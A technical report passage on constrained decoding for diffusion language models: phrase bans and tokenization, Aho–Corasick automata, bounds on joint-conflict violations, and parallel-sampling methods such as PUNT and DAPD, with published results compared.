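Banning a token sequence does not always ban the text it spells. For example, "returns" may be a single token, but a model can also write it as "return" + "s". If every fragment were in the vocabulary, a text of $n$ characters could be split in $2^{n-1}$ ways, which is 131,072 for the 18 characters of "guaranteed returns". Real vocabularies allow far fewer splits, but often more than one. A ban on a single word therefore counts as a single-token ban only if the vocabulary has just one way to spell that word. Otherwise, it is a phrase ban.

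vLLM's *logits process*, a documentation page for a library that runs language models, shows a partial solution. The code encodes each banned word twice, once with a leading space and once without, because the tokens often differ. It keeps the version with the space only if that version starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the other. A word that takes two tokens without a space and one token with it would therefore remain available in the middle of a sentence. The code does not look for other splits.

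Models mostly split a phrase into tokens the usual way because they saw that split in training. If a mask blocks it, the next most probable choice may be the same phrase in other tokens. Diffusion models may also use unusual splits because the text between two committed tokens has to fill a given number of blanks.

Banning every token that could be part of a forbidden word blocks too much. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had left-to-right models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. One of their methods banned every token that was the beginning of a forbidden word's stem or that began with the stem. This also blocked tokens that the model needed for allowed words.

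Their second method let the model finish each word and then compared its stem with the forbidden stems. If the stem matched one, the decoder went back to the first token of the word, blocked that token there and continued. *Antislop* (2025) describes a similar approach for phrases. Going back is simple in left-to-right decoding because the decoder can discard everything after the start of the phrase. In a diffusion model, tokens that depend on the phrase may be on both sides of it.

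### An automaton that finds phrases

A finite automaton can express a list of phrase bans compactly. The standard construction, the Aho–Corasick automaton, searches for all the phrases in one pass. It starts with a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a path. Each state represents the longest stretch of recent text that could still grow into a listed phrase. A failure link leads from each state to the state for the next-longest such stretch.

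For example, suppose the banned phrases are "risk free returns" and "free trial", and the text so far ends in "risk free". If the next word is "trial", it doesn't continue the first phrase, so the automaton follows the failure link to the state for "free", where "trial" completes the second phrase. *RACER* (2026) explains that implementations often replace the failure links with direct transitions to the right state. The resulting automaton is deterministic, with exactly one next state for each state and token.

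To turn the search into a ban, the engineer makes the automaton reject the text as soon as it contains a banned phrase. For "guaranteed returns", the automaton needs only two states besides the rejecting one. It is in the second state if the last token was "guaranteed" and in the first otherwise. From the second state, "returns" leads to rejection, another "guaranteed" leaves the state unchanged, and any other token leads back to the first.

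The automaton needs at most one state for each token in the list, plus a starting state. A list of 100 four-token phrases needs at most 401 states. That is well within practical limits, since Dang and Ermon ran automata with about 1,000 states for function calling.

Building the automaton from characters instead of tokens also solves the problem of alternative splits. *Boundary-Free Contextual Biasing* (2026) does this for speech recognition, using a list of words to favour. It precomputes a table of the state each token leads to by following the token's characters one by one. The same table can enforce a ban if it marks a token as forbidden wherever its characters complete a banned phrase. The ban then blocks "returns" whether it is one token or "return" + "s". The engineer still has to list variants with capital letters or extra spaces, and mark word boundaries if a banned word can occur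 inside a harmless one.

Requiring phrases can take many more automaton states than banning them. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) points out that an automaton for required words or phrases may have to track which of them have already appeared, so in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially. Twenty required phrases have $2^{20}$ possible subsets, more than a million. A ban needs no such record, because any text the automaton has not yet rejected contains none of the banned phrases.

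To enforce a ban expressed as an automaton, a decoder has to use the automaton to choose tokens jointly. If it uses the automaton only to compute a mask for each position, it can still write both words of "guaranteed returns" in the same step.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of phrase bans or bad-word lists on a diffusion language model, so how often these models write banned phrases in practice is an open question. Dang and Ermon tested function calls, puzzles, database queries and mathematics, while Mündler and colleagues tested C++, JSON and descriptions of molecules. The nearest work is on more general methods. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) adds an optimisation step to denoising to make whole sequences follow rules, including safety requirements. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) adds a bias to the network's scores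 and is designed for constraints that break down into separate parts. A finite bias at each position can make a phrase less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Banning a meaning

Even a perfect ban on a phrase doesn't stop a model from expressing the same meaning in other words, such as "you cannot lose money" instead of "guaranteed returns".

In the Taboo experiments, 34.0% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, followed the rules of the game without a ban, and 98.5% did with the ban on word stems. To see whether the descriptions still pointed to the target word, Candussio and colleagues checked whether the target's first token was among a judge model's ten most probable guesses. With Gemma as the judge, it was in 17.0% of cases under the backtracking method and 11.3% when the prompt only asked the model to avoid the forbidden words. The judges were weak guessers, so all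 the rates are low, but enforcing the ban did not make the target harder to guess.

Candussio and colleagues also tried steering the network's internal activations away from the forbidden concepts. Only about 56% of the descriptions then followed the rules, and the same judge's guesses included the target in 21.1% of cases.

String bans can also block text that the user wants. *Antislop* gives the example of the word "tapestry", which an operator may want to discourage in general but not in an essay about tapestries. It proposes a softer ban that allows a pattern if its probability is high enough compared with the alternatives. But this relies on the network's probabilities to reflect when the word is appropriate.

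Nobody can list all the strings that express a meaning, so a ban on a meaning has no defined feasible set to test, and no automaton can capture it. To enforce such a ban, a classifier or a person has to judge the whole text, and that judgement can be wrong.

### The classes compared

The batch sizes below assume that all the positions involved are blank and that the constraint in question is the only one.

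| Class | Example | Do per-position masks protect it? | Smallest failing batch | Simplest formalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token ban | One token never appears | Yes | None | List for each position |
| Fixed template text | Opening of a JSON object | Yes | None | List for each position |
| Pre-filled cells | Given digits in Sudoku | Yes | None | List for each position |
| Type or one-token label at a known position | "yes" or "no" | Yes | None | List for each position |
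| Label of several tokens | "medical_coding" or "medical_records" | No | 2 | Finite automaton |
| Adjacency | No token twice in a row | No | 2 | Finite automaton |
| Bracket nesting | "(" must pair with ")" | No | 2 | Context-free grammar, or a finite automaton if depth is limited |
| Unique keys | "name" at most once | No | 2 | Set of keys used so far |
| Required keys | "id" in one of five slots | No | 5 here; $s-m+1$ in general, but at least 2 | Set of keys used so far |
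| Equality | An answer and its repeat | No | 2 | Table of allowed pairs |
| Reference | An action by one of two declared users | No | 3 | Table of allowed combinations |
| Counting | Exactly two "add" commands among ten | No | 3 here; $\min(m, n-m)+1$ in general | Finite automaton with a running count |
| Two-token phrase ban | "guaranteed returns" | No | 2 | Aho–Corasick automaton |
| Longer phrase ban | "no hidden fees" | No | 3 here; the phrase's length in general | Aho–Corasick automaton |
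| Ban on a meaning | No promise of profit in any wording | No | Undefined | None |

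## Estimating and measuring how often allowed tokens combine into a forbidden output

When a constraint fails the product-set test, a decoder with exact masks may violate it in half of its outputs or almost never, so an engineer needs to estimate how often this happens.

### Correct probabilities and wrong combinations

As the decimal-point example showed, even a network with perfect predictions can produce conflicts. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) uses a toy dataset of 100 sequences, each five tokens long. The third and fourth tokens are always C and D, the fifth is different in every sequence, and the first two form one of four pairs. Given only C and D, a fully trained network gives A a probability of 0.55 and A′ 0.45 at position 1, and it gives B 0.69 and B′ 0.31 at position 2. These figures match the data exactly, but independent draws produce the pairs in the wrong proportions:

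| Pair | Sequences out of 100 | Share of independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 34 | 38% |
| A B′ | 21 | 17% |
| A′ B | 35 | 31% |
| A′ B′ | 10 | 14% |

A decoder that takes the most probable token at each position outputs A B, although A′ B is the most common pair in the data.

All four pairs occur in the data, so none of them is forbidden. But suppose we delete the ten sequences that begin with A′ B′ and forbid that pair. A′ now begins 35 of the remaining 90 sequences, and B′ comes second in 21 of them. A network that has learned the new data perfectly produces A′ B′ with probability 35/90 × 21/90, or about 9.1%, even though the pair never occurs in that data. Exact masks don't prevent this, because A′ and B′ each appear in valid sequences.

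The "brain brain" duplication in LLaDA-8B-Instruct has the same cause. If the network gave "brain" a probability of 0.3 (an invented figure) at each of two neighbouring blanks, sampling both at once would write the word twice 9% of the time. Jin and colleagues note that the problem is most visible when the decoder cannot revise the tokens it commits and takes far fewer steps than there are tokens. They add that users of large masked models often avoid it by filling one position per run or by sampling at an extremely low temperature, which makes the decoder choose the most probable token almost every time.

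A low temperature is not enough to prevent invalid combinations if the decoder fills many positions at once. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* shows a model's top predictions for a long row of blanks, and most of those far from the prompt are commas. A decoder that committed them all at once would write dozens of commas in a row, even without randomness.

### Model error and total correlation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a reference distribution $q$. It is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over outcomes drawn from $q$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

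Let $q$ be the true distribution of the tokens in a batch $B$, given the row so far, and let $q_i$ be its marginal at position $i$, meaning the distribution of that one token. The decoder draws each token from the network's prediction $p_i$ instead. Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, split the resulting error into two parts, following earlier work by Ben-Hamu and colleagues:

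$$D\Big(q\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in B}p_i\Big)=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in B}D(q_i\,\|\,p_i)}_{\text{model error }E}+\underbrace{D\Big(q\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in B}q_i\Big)}_{\text{total correlation }T}$$

The model error $E$ is the sum of the errors in the separate predictions, and better training can reduce it to zero. The total correlation $T$ comes from treating the positions as independent when they are not. It depends only on the true distribution and the choice of batch, so improving the network does not change it.

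### A bound on the violation rate

Total correlation limits how often a perfect network can break a constraint. The bound below is new in this report and follows from a standard inequality.

Suppose the true distribution never violates the constraint, so all its probability lies in the feasible set $F$. Suppose also that the network's marginals are exact, so the decoder draws a combination $y$ with probability $P(y)=\prod_i q_i(y_i)$. Then

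$$T=-\sum_{y\in F}q(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\;\ge\;-\ln\sum_{y\in F}P(y)=-\ln P(F).$$

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. (The sum on the left skips any combination with $q(y)=0$.) $P(F)$ is the probability that the decoder draws a valid combination, and the inequality puts it at $e^{-T}$ or more. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le 1-e^{-T}.$$

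We can check this on two fair bits that must be equal. The valid outputs 00 and 11 each have true probability 1/2, while independent draws give each 1/4. So $T=\ln 2$ and the bound is 1/2. Independent draws produce 01 or 10 half the time, so the bound is exact here.

The bound is also exact for the ten commands in ScanAndAdd. Their total correlation of 1.727 bits gives a bound of $1-2^{-1.727}$, or 69.8%, which is the rate of wrong counts that Webb and colleagues predicted.

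In general, the bound equals the actual rate when the true distribution is the one we would get by drawing the tokens independently and discarding invalid combinations. Otherwise the bound is too high. For the 90 sequences above, $T$ is 0.137, which gives a bound of 12.8% against an actual rate of 9.1%. The gap can be much wider, because $T$ includes every dependence between the tokens, even those irrelevant to the constraint. If a text names either "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and each word is one token, $T$ is again $\ln 2$ and the bound is 50%, even for a rule that bans only digits and so is never violated.

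### What masks change in the bound

The same argument works for an imperfect network if $T$ is replaced by $E+T$:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le 1-e^{-(E+T)}.$$

Per-position masks can reduce the model error but not the total correlation. Let $Z_i$ be the total probability the network gives to the allowed tokens at position $i$. Masking removes the other tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by $Z_i$, which lowers the model error at that position by $\ln(1/Z_i)$. If the network puts 80% of its probability on allowed tokens, the reduction is 0.22. A perfect network already gives no probability to tokens outside the exact masks, so masking changes nothing, and all of the network's violations are joint conflicts.

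Phrase bans need more care, because the true distribution of text usually contains the banned phrase. If A′ B, the most common pair in the original 100 sequences, is banned, independent draws produce it 31% of the time, and drawing whole sequences from the data would produce it 35% of the time. Both rates are far above the maximum of 1.5% that the data's total correlation of 0.015 would suggest.

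To apply the bound, $q$ must be the distribution of the 65 sequences that remain after the ban. The network learned from all 100, so its predictions are wrong for this target. The model error is 0.26 and the total correlation is 0.13, which gives a bound of 32%, close to the actual 31%. The exact masks again remove nothing, since all four tokens still occur in permitted pairs. A low total correlation in ordinary text is therefore not evidence that a phrase ban is safe.

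### Predicting the rate for one batch

Nobody knows the true distribution for real text, so an engineer can't compute $T$ directly. Sahin and colleagues instead measured dependence between positions using the network's predictions. They had LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-7B-Base answer 100 problems from each of four maths and coding benchmarks, filling eight positions per step. At five points in each answer, they filled only the position with the highest-confidence prediction in the batch and ran the network again. They then measured how much the predictions at the other seven positions had changed.

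A position's confidence barely predicted this change. Within a batch, the average rank correlation between the two was between −0.11 and 0.12 for every combination of model and benchmark. A correlation of zero means no relationship, and −1 would mean that more confident positions always changed less. This result agrees with Webb and colleagues' proof that per-position probabilities cannot reveal dependence between positions.

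An engineer can estimate violations more simply, without $T$ or another run of the network, because after one run the decoder already has every distribution it will draw from. The engineer can save these distributions, apply the masks, draw the batch several thousand times and check each result against the constraint. The share of invalid draws estimates the violation rate for that batch. If blanks remain after the batch is filled, the check must determine whether the row can still be completed, because a conflict may involve tokens that are not yet in place.

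When two adjacent blanks are filled at once, the probability of writing a banned two-token phrase is the product of the two tokens' probabilities. If the network assigns 0.3 to "guaranteed" at one blank and 0.4 to "returns" at the next, the banned phrase appears with probability 0.12. If both tokens pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, the probability is at least 0.81.

A decoder that always takes the most probable token produces only one combination from a given row, and that combination either breaks the constraint or does not. Its violation rate is therefore meaningful only across many prompts, and the bound gives no information about a single row.

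### How small rates add up

A rate that looks harmless for one batch can ruin a long output. Suppose a JSON object contains twenty linked pairs, such as a key and the type of its value, and the decoder fills both halves of each pair in the same step. If each pair has a 5% chance of conflict and the pairs fail independently, the share of valid outputs is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

Almost two outputs in three are invalid. To keep 99% of the outputs valid, each pair could fail only about once in 2,000 draws.

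Failures in real text may not be independent. With twenty pairs that each fail in 5% of outputs, the share of valid outputs could be anywhere from 95%, if all the pairs always fail together, to zero, if no two ever fail in the same output, since twenty times 5% is 100%. An engineer who has measured only the failure rate per pair therefore still has to measure how many whole outputs are valid.

### The closest published test of per-position masks

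Suresh and colleagues compared DINGO, which chooses all the tokens in a block together, with Greedy Constrained, a baseline they modelled on left-to-right decoders. The baseline goes through the block and uses a finite automaton to build a mask at each position, with a one for every token it treats as valid and a zero for the rest. It multiplies the network's probabilities by the mask, and the decoder chooses from the tokens that remain.

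The description of the baseline does not specify whether the mask at one position accounts for tokens chosen earlier in the same pass. The baseline can produce joint conflicts if the mask ignores those tokens. If the mask accounts for them, the pass works much like left-to-right decoding, and a token cannot conflict with the ones just chosen to its left.

For the JSON test, a model received a schema and a request and had to write a matching object. It generated 128 tokens in a single block over 64 steps, an average of two per step, and always took the most probable token. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a JSON parser accepted. The "either" column counts a problem as solved if the run without masks or the run with masks succeeded.

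| Model | No masks | Greedy Constrained | Either | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 87 | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 91 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 59 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Dream-7B-Base | 18 | 23 | 35 | 100 |

Masks helped the two base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, and harmed the two instruction-tuned ones. According to the "either" column, Dream-Instruct's output parsed only without masks for 63% of the problems and only with them for 6%.

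Joint conflicts under exact masks cannot explain this loss on their own. In the formal description by Suresh and colleagues, the model decides which positions to fill before the decoder applies the constraint. Suppose a run without masks ends in an output that satisfies the constraint. Every token it committed belongs to that output, so an exact mask would have allowed each one and left it the most probable choice. The run with exact masks would therefore commit the same tokens in the same order and end in the same valid output, although exact masks can still fail to repair an invalid one.

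So either the masks were not exact, or the constraint excluded text that the parser accepts. Suresh and colleagues turned each schema into a regular expression (a pattern that a finite automaton can check), which may have been stricter than the schema about, for instance, spaces or the order of keys. If so, the masks would have forced the model away from the format it was most likely to produce, which could have led to joint conflicts.

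Suresh and colleagues themselves give two reasons for the baseline's failures. One is greedy distortion, which means that choosing the best allowed token at each position can lead to a whole output that the model considers unlikely. The other is that the baseline guarantees only the beginning of a valid output, which may be unfinished when the block is full. An unfinished object is not a joint conflict, because more tokens could still complete it. They did not count the causes separately, so the 70% of Dream-Instruct outputs that failed to parse cannot serve as an estimate of the joint conflict rate. (DINGO's formal guarantee also covers only valid beginnings, so its 100% is an experimental result.)

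Suresh and colleagues also tested masks on maths word problems, where the model could write freely except inside marked expressions, which had to follow a fixed syntax. Masks helped every model on this task. The share of syntactically valid answers rose from 35% to 98% for LLaDA-Instruct and from 61% to 93% for Dream-Instruct. These runs also produced 128 tokens in 64 steps, but in eight blocks instead of one. The average batch size was therefore the same as in the JSON test, so it alone cannot explain Dream-Instruct's 30% there.

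The abstract of Suresh and colleagues' 2025 NeurIPS paper repeats the preprint's claim that DINGO improves on unconstrained inference by up to 68 percentage points. The preprint's JSON results include a larger gap of 85 points for Dream-Base, with 100% of outputs matching the schema under DINGO and 15% without constraints. The 68-point figure matches DINGO's lead over that model's "either" result of 32%.

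### Validity without masks

Dang and Ermon report how often models satisfy a constraint without masks. In their function-calling tests, an output counted as valid only if it matched the schema of an available function, which is a stricter requirement than parsing as JSON. The models wrote 256 tokens in 128 steps, again two per step on average. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Dream-7B's JSON output was valid in 86.7% of cases when the model took the most probable tokens and in 31.2% when it sampled at temperature 1. LLaDA-8B's rate fell only from 89.5% to 84.7%.

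The difference between the models may come partly from how they choose positions. Dream's entropy rule does not depend on which token the decoder draws, whereas LLaDA's rule makes the decoder less likely to commit an improbable token. An engineer therefore cannot assume that sampling will affect validity in one model as it does in another.

Validity also depends on the output format. When Dang and Ermon asked for the calls in Python syntax instead of JSON, Dream's validity without sampling fell from 86.7% to 36.0% at the same batch size. They conclude that the model can often identify which function to call but not write the call correctly. This suggests that poor predictions at individual positions are a large part of the problem, and masks can correct some of those.

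Their examples of invalid outputs support this reading. In one, the model answered in prose instead of calling a function. In another, it wrote "PerPage" where the schema required "perPage", and in a third it called a function that did not exist. If the model had filled one position at a time, an exact mask would have blocked a wrong token in each of these outputs. A fourth output misspelled the parameter name "directed_by" as "ddirected_by". The extra letter could have come from two positions filled together or from a single bad prediction, and we can't tell which from the final text.

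Dang and Ermon also reduced the number of steps from 256 to 16 on the leaderboard's simple cases. For a 256-token output, this raises the average number of tokens filled per step from one to sixteen. Without constraints, accuracy dropped sharply, which they attribute to more invalid tokens. With their method, which chooses tokens jointly from the valid outputs, accuracy fell much less.

We would expect this if larger batches caused more joint conflicts, but the experiment cannot isolate those conflicts. The comparison measured accuracy, and a valid call can still contain the wrong value. With fewer steps, the network also predicts more tokens while most of the row is still blank, so the separate predictions get worse. Because the baseline had no masks, its invalid outputs include all the errors that masks would have prevented.

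### Measuring joint conflicts separately

A suitable experiment would use exact masks and vary the batch size. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a measurement on a large diffusion language model. Zhang and colleagues' parity experiment came close with a different approach. It drew from known probabilities, which removed network error, but it used blocks of eight bits.

The constraint, such as a phrase ban or a short JSON schema, should be small enough for the masks to be exact. Exact masks have to account for the committed tokens on both sides and the number of positions left. The decoder recomputes the masks before every step. The experiment compares batches of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens on the same prompts, with the same block size, temperature and rule for choosing positions. A decoder with a confidence threshold has no fixed batch size, so the experiment has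 to record how many tokens the decoder commits at each step.

After every step, a checker determines whether the row can still become a valid output. If the row could become valid before the batch but not after it, the batch contains a joint conflict, because the masks had allowed each of its tokens separately. This test does not depend on the quality of the network's predictions, so worse predictions at larger batch sizes may change the conflict rate but cannot cause a misclassification. The run should stop at the first conflict and save the batch, since every later mask would be empty.

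Outputs that fail only because they run out of room should be counted separately. For example, two tokens filled together may each start a new JSON field when there is room for only one. The checker can identify these cases by testing the row with and without the length limit. If the row can be completed only without the limit, length was the only problem. Truncation is more likely when the decoder commits end-of-text tokens early, because they leave less room for the answer. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* found that LLaDA's average confidence fell over the first 15 or so blanks, then rose again near the end of a 128-token response, often because of these tokens.

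Finally, an independent parser reads the finished text. It should work on characters, not on the tokens the checker saw, because a banned phrase can appear in an unexpected split. It should also enforce the whole rule. A standard JSON parser that silently accepts repeated keys would miss one of the most likely conflicts. The outcomes then fall into four groups:

| Result | Classification |
|---|---|
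| The parser accepts the finished text | Valid output |
| A batch leaves no valid completion of any length | Joint conflict |
| A batch leaves only completions that are too long | Truncation |
| The checker accepts the finished text but the parser does not | Masks and rule do not match |

Two controls test the setup. There should be no conflicts or truncation when decoding one token per step, or at any batch size when the constraint passes the product-set test, as a fixed template with one-token labels does. Any that appear in either control indicate inexact masks or an error in the checker.

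If conflicts are rare, counting failed outputs takes many runs. The saved predictions can reduce that number. At each step, the experimenter estimates the chance of a conflict by drawing the batch repeatedly, as described above, and then continues the run with a draw that has no conflict. If the estimated chances are $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_N$, the product

$$(1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_N)$$

averaged over many such runs, estimates the share of outputs that would have been free of conflicts. For this calculation, a draw that runs out of room counts as a conflict too, and the experimenter can estimate its share separately.

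If $n$ independent outputs are all valid, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. So 300 valid outputs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and an operator who needs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 would have to check about 30,000 outputs without finding a failure.

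## Choosing which positions to fill together

A decoder can make joint conflicts rarer if it avoids filling positions that depend on each other in the same batch. It still draws each token independently.

### One position per step

Filling one position per step avoids joint conflicts if the masks are exact, but it is slow. *DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct without constraints. Filling one position at a time took 256 model runs per answer, produced 20.4 tokens per second and solved 39.0% of the tasks. Fast-dLLM, a decoder that commits every position above a confidence threshold, took 92.1 runs on average, produced 51.4 tokens per second and solved 37.2%.

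Using more steps, but still fewer than one per token, lowers the error only gradually. Zhao and Cai (2026), in *Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models*, analyse a decoder that chooses both the size of each batch and its positions at random. For an output of $L$ tokens in $K$ steps, they prove that the expected error from independent draws is at most a constant times

$$\frac{T\log L}{K},$$

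where $T$ is the total correlation of the whole output. Halving this bound takes twice as many steps. It never reaches zero, so it cannot rule out a violation, and the network's own errors come on top.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold does give some protection. Suppose the network's probabilities are exact, the true distribution never breaks the rule, and the decoder takes the most probable token at each position. Let $c_i$ be the probability of that token at position $i$. Adding up the chances that each token is wrong shows that the true probability of the whole combination is at least

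$$1-\sum_i(1-c_i).$$

If this is above zero, the combination occurs in the true distribution and so obeys the rule. Under these assumptions, two positions that each have confidence above 0.5 cannot conflict.

A decoder that fills only high-confidence positions can still break a constraint when it fills many of them at once. Suppose exactly one of twenty list items must have the label "primary", and each item is equally likely to be the one. Every item then has a 95% chance of having some other label. A decoder with a confidence threshold of 0.9 fills all twenty at once and never writes "primary". Even exact per-position masks allow this, because any single item can have another label as long as a different item is "primary".

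Fast-dLLM also has a version that accounts for how many positions are filled together. As Sahin and colleagues state it, the decoder can commit $n$ positions together only if $n(1-c_{\min})<f$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest confidence among them and $f$ is a setting. With $f=1$, the decoder in our example stops at nineteen items, and the mask then forces "primary" on the last one. The protection no longer holds when $f$ is above 1, and Sahin and colleagues tested values up to 12.

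Sampling positions independently can also break a rule that links them. If two fields must be equal and each is "yes" with probability 0.9, independent draws disagree 18% of the time. EB-Sampler, by Ben-Hamu and colleagues, limits this kind of error with an entropy budget. It requires the sum of the entropies of the positions in a batch, excluding the largest, to stay below a limit $\gamma$. Total correlation can never exceed that sum, so by the bound from the previous section, the probability that a batch violates the rule is at most $1-e^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma=0.1$ nats, this is 9.5%. The result again assumes exact probabilities and a true distribution that obeys the rule.

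Two confident positions can conflict because these assumptions fail in practice. For example, a banned phrase may be common in the training text. Masking can also inflate confidence. Suppose the network gives "name" a probability of 0.30 and "age" 0.02 at both key slots of a JSON object, and the rest to keys that the schema forbids. After masking, "name" has a probability of about 0.94 in both slots, so a decoder with a threshold of 0.9 writes it twice.

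### Testing whether one token changes another

Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, introduced PUNT, a sampler that tries out tokens before it commits any. It works as follows when four positions A, B, C and D are blank, in descending order of confidence:

1. The decoder runs the network and draws a candidate token for each blank.
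2. It temporarily inserts the candidates at A and B and runs the network again. If the prediction at C or D has changed by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, measured by KL divergence, it drops that position from the batch.
3. It goes back to the original row and inserts the candidates at A and, if C is still in the batch, at C. It runs the network once more and tests B and D in the same way.
4. It commits the candidates at the positions that remain.

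With more blanks, each round divides them differently, so that any two are on opposite sides at least once. The most confident position always stays in the batch. For $m$ blanks, the tests take $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ extra runs. With 256 blanks, that makes nine runs including the original, so PUNT is faster than filling one position at a time only if it commits more than nine tokens in that step.

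PUNT works best for long responses. On IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether responses follow instructions about format and content, Azangulov and colleagues report accuracy up to 16% higher than with other samplers, including one that fills a single position per step. They also saw the model write an article's headings first and the sections later, when it could generate text under different headings in parallel. On short programming answers, PUNT took fewer steps than EB-Sampler, but the two did about equally well for the same number of network runs.

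PUNT can detect many conflicts if the network has learned the rule. When two fields must be equal, inserting one value changes the prediction for the other, so the decoder does not fill both together. But PUNT can miss rules that involve many positions. In the eight-bit parity example, each round inserts four bits and leaves four blank. The four inserted bits give no information about any single blank one, so no prediction changes. PUNT then commits all eight bits together, and half of the results break the rule.

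Azangulov and colleagues assume that if a group of tokens does not affect a prediction, no part of the group does either. Parity satisfies this assumption, so the assumption alone does not guarantee that the tokens in the final batch are independent of each other.

### Reading dependence from attention

DAPD needs no extra runs of the network. It uses the attention weights, which determine how much information each position takes from every other position during prediction. Kim and colleagues treat strong attention between two blanks as a sign that their tokens depend on each other.

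At each step, the decoder averages the weights over the last 30% of the network's layers. It then scores each pair of blanks by averaging the weights in the two directions. If the score is above a threshold, the decoder links the two blanks in a graph, where each link represents a dependency.

The decoder then chooses an independent set, a group of blanks with no direct links between them. It ranks the blanks by total link score multiplied by confidence, then goes down the list, adding each blank that has no link to those already chosen. Filling strongly connected positions first helps later steps because it removes many links at once. When fewer than half of the positions are still blank, the decoder also uses a confidence threshold of 0.9.

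On HumanEval, DAPD produced 106.0 tokens per second, about five times as many as filling one position at a time, but solved 36.6% of the tasks instead of 39.0%. When Kim and colleagues put five unrelated trivia questions in one prompt, DAPD worked on several answers at once and finished in 66.2 steps on average instead of 256, with almost the same accuracy. Dividing the output into blocks reduces DAPD's speed advantage. With 16 blocks, its speed on HumanEval fell to 34.6 tokens per second, although its accuracy rose to 41.5%.

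Attention is an imperfect guide to dependence. Kim and colleagues tested it on small models trained on sequences of nine digits, in which four of the digits were sums of neighbouring pairs, modulo 3. A randomly chosen linked pair had a higher attention score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 93% of the time. Attention is therefore useful for speeding up generation, but a decoder that must never break a rule cannot rely on it.

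Even a perfect graph of which positions are linked would not prevent invalid combinations. Kim and colleagues define two positions as unlinked if their tokens are independent once all the other tokens are known. Suppose three blank fields must hold the same value. Once we know one field, the other two are fixed, so learning one of them adds no information about the other. No two of the fields are therefore linked, and the decoder can fill all three together. If there are two equally likely values and each field is drawn separately, the three fields will fail to match 75% of the time.

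PUNT would catch this case, because inserting one value changes the predictions for the others. The parity rule has the opposite result, because once six of the eight bits are known, each of the last two determines the other. A correct DAPD graph therefore links every pair, and the decoder fills one bit at a time. So the form of dependence a sampler looks for matters for structured output.

### Other ways to select a batch

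ADAS, the sampler that Sahin and colleagues propose, uses attention as a penalty instead of a ban. It adds positions to the batch one by one. If $S$ is the set already chosen, a further position $i$ has the score

$$c_i-40\sum_{s\in S}A_{is}(1-c_s),$$

where $A_{is}$ is the attention from $i$ to $s$. The penalty is large when $i$ depends on a position whose token is still uncertain. It is tiny when that token is almost certain, even if the two positions are strongly linked. With an attention of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.99, the penalty is only 0.04. ADAS would therefore do little to separate two confident tokens that together form a banned phrase. Sahin and colleagues themselves warn that weak attention does not guarantee that two tokens are compatible.

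*DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) uses attention to choose the order of generation. Its sampler prioritizes the masked positions that attend most to tokens already in place, since these positions have the most context to support them. It does not check whether positions filled in the same step depend on each other, so it needs another rule, such as an entropy budget, to limit how many it fills at once.

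In *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026) train a small additional network to predict how much revealing one token would change the prediction for another. In their example, filling both blanks in "1 + _ = _" at once can give "1 + 2 = 5". The decoder starts with the leftmost blank, then adds the confident positions that depend least on those already chosen, as long as the sum of the predicted dependencies stays below a limit $\tau$.

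If the predicted dependencies are correct and the combined effect of several tokens never exceeds the sum of their separate effects, this method changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\tau$ compared with filling the same positions one at a time. So if filling them one at a time would never break the rule, filling them together breaks it with probability at most $\tau$. The eight parity bits violate the second condition, because every pair has a dependency of zero but seven bits together determine the eighth. The decoder would fill all eight at once, and half of the draws would be wrong.

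The results below come from the papers that introduced the samplers. Those papers use different tests and baselines, so the results do not show which sampler is best.

| Sampler | Signal | Extra runs per step | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUNT | Change in predictions after inserting candidates | About $\log_2$ of the number of blanks | Up to 16% higher accuracy on IFEval |
| DAPD | Attention between blanks | None | 106.0 tokens per second on HumanEval, against 20.4 one at a time; accuracy 36.6% against 39.0% |
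| ADAS | Attention to uncertain positions in the batch | None, but each run takes 3.1% longer | Average gains of 9.11 points for LLaDA and 10.46 for Dream in highly parallel decoding, at an equal number of runs |
| DOS | Attention to tokens already in place | None | 45.1% on HumanEval in 116 runs with an entropy budget, against 28.7% in 160 when ranking by confidence |
| Dependency-guided decoding | Trained predictor of dependence | None | Dream-7B 1.7 to 2.2 times faster, with similar or better accuracy |

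DOS's advantage in the table depends partly on generating the whole answer as one block. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the competing samplers scored between 40.9% and 42.1% on HumanEval when given blocks of 32 tokens, while DOS scored 42.7% without blocks or an entropy budget.

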